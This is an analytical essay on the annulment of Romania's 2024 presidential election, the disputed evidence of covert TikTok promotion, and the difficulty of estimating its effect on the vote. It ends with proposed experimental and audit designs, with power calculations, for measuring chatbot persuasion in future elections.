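Călin Georgescu, an independent far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. He received more than two million votes, or 22.94%, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). Romania's Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. On 4 December, the president declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled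 the whole election.

*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the grounds for the annulment. Material promoting Georgescu lacked the labels that the law requires on election advertising, and the campaign misused social media algorithms to spread it. He had declared no spending, which the intelligence notes contradicted. The court also referred to the non-transparent use of artificial intelligence, but neither summary of its ruling identifies an AI system or an AI-written message. The case is therefore more about online promotion in general than about AI persuasion.

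The court concluded that all this had distorted the vote. In a November 2026 statement, quoted by Rachieru (2026) in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*, Romania's presidency argued that the court didn't need to work out by how much. The presidency acknowledged that the court's evidence had been incomplete at the time, but said that later checks had confirmed it. This is a defensible legal standard, because a court can enforce campaign rules without proving that a breach changed the winner. But it leaves open how much the vote was distorted, which is the main question for anyone trying to measure persuasion.

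Later investigations have mostly focused on who ran the campaign. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general blamed a large Russian operation, as Romania Insider reported in *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). But TikTok's submissions to the European Commission, quoted by the House Judiciary Committee, list three covert networks, none of them run from Russia. Only one promoted Georgescu, and it operated from Romania and had fewer than 2,000 followers. The committee also cites a BBC report that, according to the Romanian tax authority, the centre-right National Liberal Party had paid for a campaign that officials had linked to Russia.

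None of these sources is neutral. The committee wanted to show that European regulators were suppressing political speech, and TikTok was under investigation for failing to prevent interference. TikTok's figures also changed. It later described a network of 27,217 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to post comments promoting Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). TikTok dated this network to December 2024. If that is when the accounts were active, not just when TikTok found them, they can't have affected the first round in November.

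Even a complete list of accounts and payments wouldn't show how many people would have voted for Georgescu without them. An experiment would estimate this number, called the counterfactual, with a control group, but Romania had none. The presidency's evidence of an effect is that Georgescu polled at 3% two weeks before the vote and then won 23%. This comparison measures the effect of the unlawful promotion only if the promotion caused the whole rise. Polls may have missed existing supporters, undecided voters may have chosen him for other reasons, and lawful videos may have persuaded people too.

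Georgescu needed only part of his rise to reach the runoff. To miss it, he would have had to finish behind both Elena Lasconi, who came second, and Marcel Ciolacu, who came third. Those two were fewer than 3,000 votes apart, and each was about 350,000 votes behind him. If the promotion won him votes that would otherwise have gone to minor candidates or to nobody, it had to win about 350,000, roughly one in six of his total, to put him in the runoff. If it took votes equally from Lasconi and Ciolacu, about 233,000 would have been enough, because each vote taken also lowered a rival's total.

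If half of the roughly 9.2 million people who voted saw the promotion, its average effect on them would have to be about 7.6 percentage points in the first case and 5.1 points in the second to have put Georgescu in the runoff. Both are well above the average effects of American campaign advertisements in experiments. But those advertisements were mostly for familiar candidates, and a leaflet about a little-known judge in North Carolina had an estimated effect of about 9 points. Known effect sizes therefore don't settle whether the promotion put Georgescu in the runoff.

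Data from TikTok on who saw which videos would narrow the range of possible effects, but people who watched many of them probably already differed from other voters. Goanta and colleagues note that journalists could study TikTok only from outside, and that the intelligence agencies haven't made clear how they investigated it. The repeat election in May 2025 can't serve as a control group either, because the authorities barred Georgescu from standing.

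The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint without examining the evidence, because the right he relied on covers elections to a legislature, and Romania's president isn't part of one. In late November 2026, President Nicușor Dan said that Russian interference had not been the legal ground for the annulment, then clarified that Russia had still tried to manipulate the election (Elbers, *2024*, 2026). Two years after the annulment, Romania still had no official report on what happened, according to Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026).

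### Designs that could work

Researchers could learn much more from future elections if they set up the comparison before the vote. This table shows the smallest effect that each of four designs would detect with 80% power. The sizes are illustrative, and the paragraphs below explain the assumptions.

| Design | Size | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot against a placebo chatbot | 4,400 people per group who chat and answer a survey | 3 pp per conversation |
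| Staggered launch across precincts | 500 precincts per group | 0.5 pp in a precinct's vote share |
| Panel with donated chat logs | 1,500 users and 8,500 others | 2 pp difference between them |
| Audit of an assistant | 157,000 answers per version | 0.5 pp in how often it favours a party |

The chatbot experiment requires a real campaign to give some of the people who agree to talk a conversation about something else. Detecting an effect of 2 percentage points would take 9,800 people per group, and detecting 1 point would take 39,000. The Wisconsin campaign reported 21,316 conversations. If it had split them evenly between the two groups, it could have detected an effect of 1.9 points with everyone answering a later survey, or about 4.3 points with a fifth answering. Researchers measuring turnout could use official records instead of a survey. They should also get the campaign to agree,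 before anyone knows the result, that it will be published. Otherwise, the public may hear only about the successes.

A campaign that won't withhold its message may agree to deliver it to voters in random order. Nickerson's 2005 paper includes this design. If money or time runs out, the people not yet reached form a fair control group. Precincts can also be treated in random order, but an election produces only one set of totals, so some precincts must not have received the message by election day. If the result in a typical precinct differs by about 3 percentage points from what its past votes predict, 500 precincts per group are enough to detect a change of 0.5 points.

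That effect is an average over everyone who votes in the precinct. If 2% of them talk to the chatbot, the conversations would have to change support among those voters by an average of about 27 points to produce it. If 20% use a new feature in a popular assistant, an average change of about 2.7 points would be enough. Staggered launches are therefore better suited to studying widely used products than campaign bots. A company could randomise something neutral, such as a link to official voting information, without favouring a candidate.

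A panel would follow the same people through an election, using surveys and donated chat logs. If 15% of 10,000 members use chatbots to learn about the election, and past vote explains three quarters of the variation in their votes, researchers could detect a difference of 2 percentage points between users and non-users. They couldn't conclude that the chatbots caused the difference, because people choose whether to use them. Researchers could instead encourage a random half of the panel to consult an assistant. If this raised use by 20 percentage points, they could detect only an effect of about 7 percentage points or more among people who used an assistant because of the encouragement. The logs would be most valuable for showing what assistants tell real voters, which researchers could then test in other experiments.

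Audits are by far the cheapest, because a computer can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) examined how ChatGPT and Gemini scored the parties in that year's European Parliament elections. In one set of answers about Romania, the National Liberal Party's average recommendation score was 7.15 and AUR's was 2.85. For each party, the standard deviation across answers was less than half a point. With so little variation, 100 answers to each of two versions of a question would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 points in the average score, for example when the user sounds young in one version and old in the other.

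An audit measures what an assistant tells people, so researchers would need an experiment to find out how voters respond. They could randomly assign people to see slanted or neutral answers, then ask how they would vote. Detecting an effect of 2 percentage points would take 9,800 people per group, but detecting one of 0.1 points would take 3.9 million. If 20 million voters used the assistant, that smaller effect would still change 20,000 votes.
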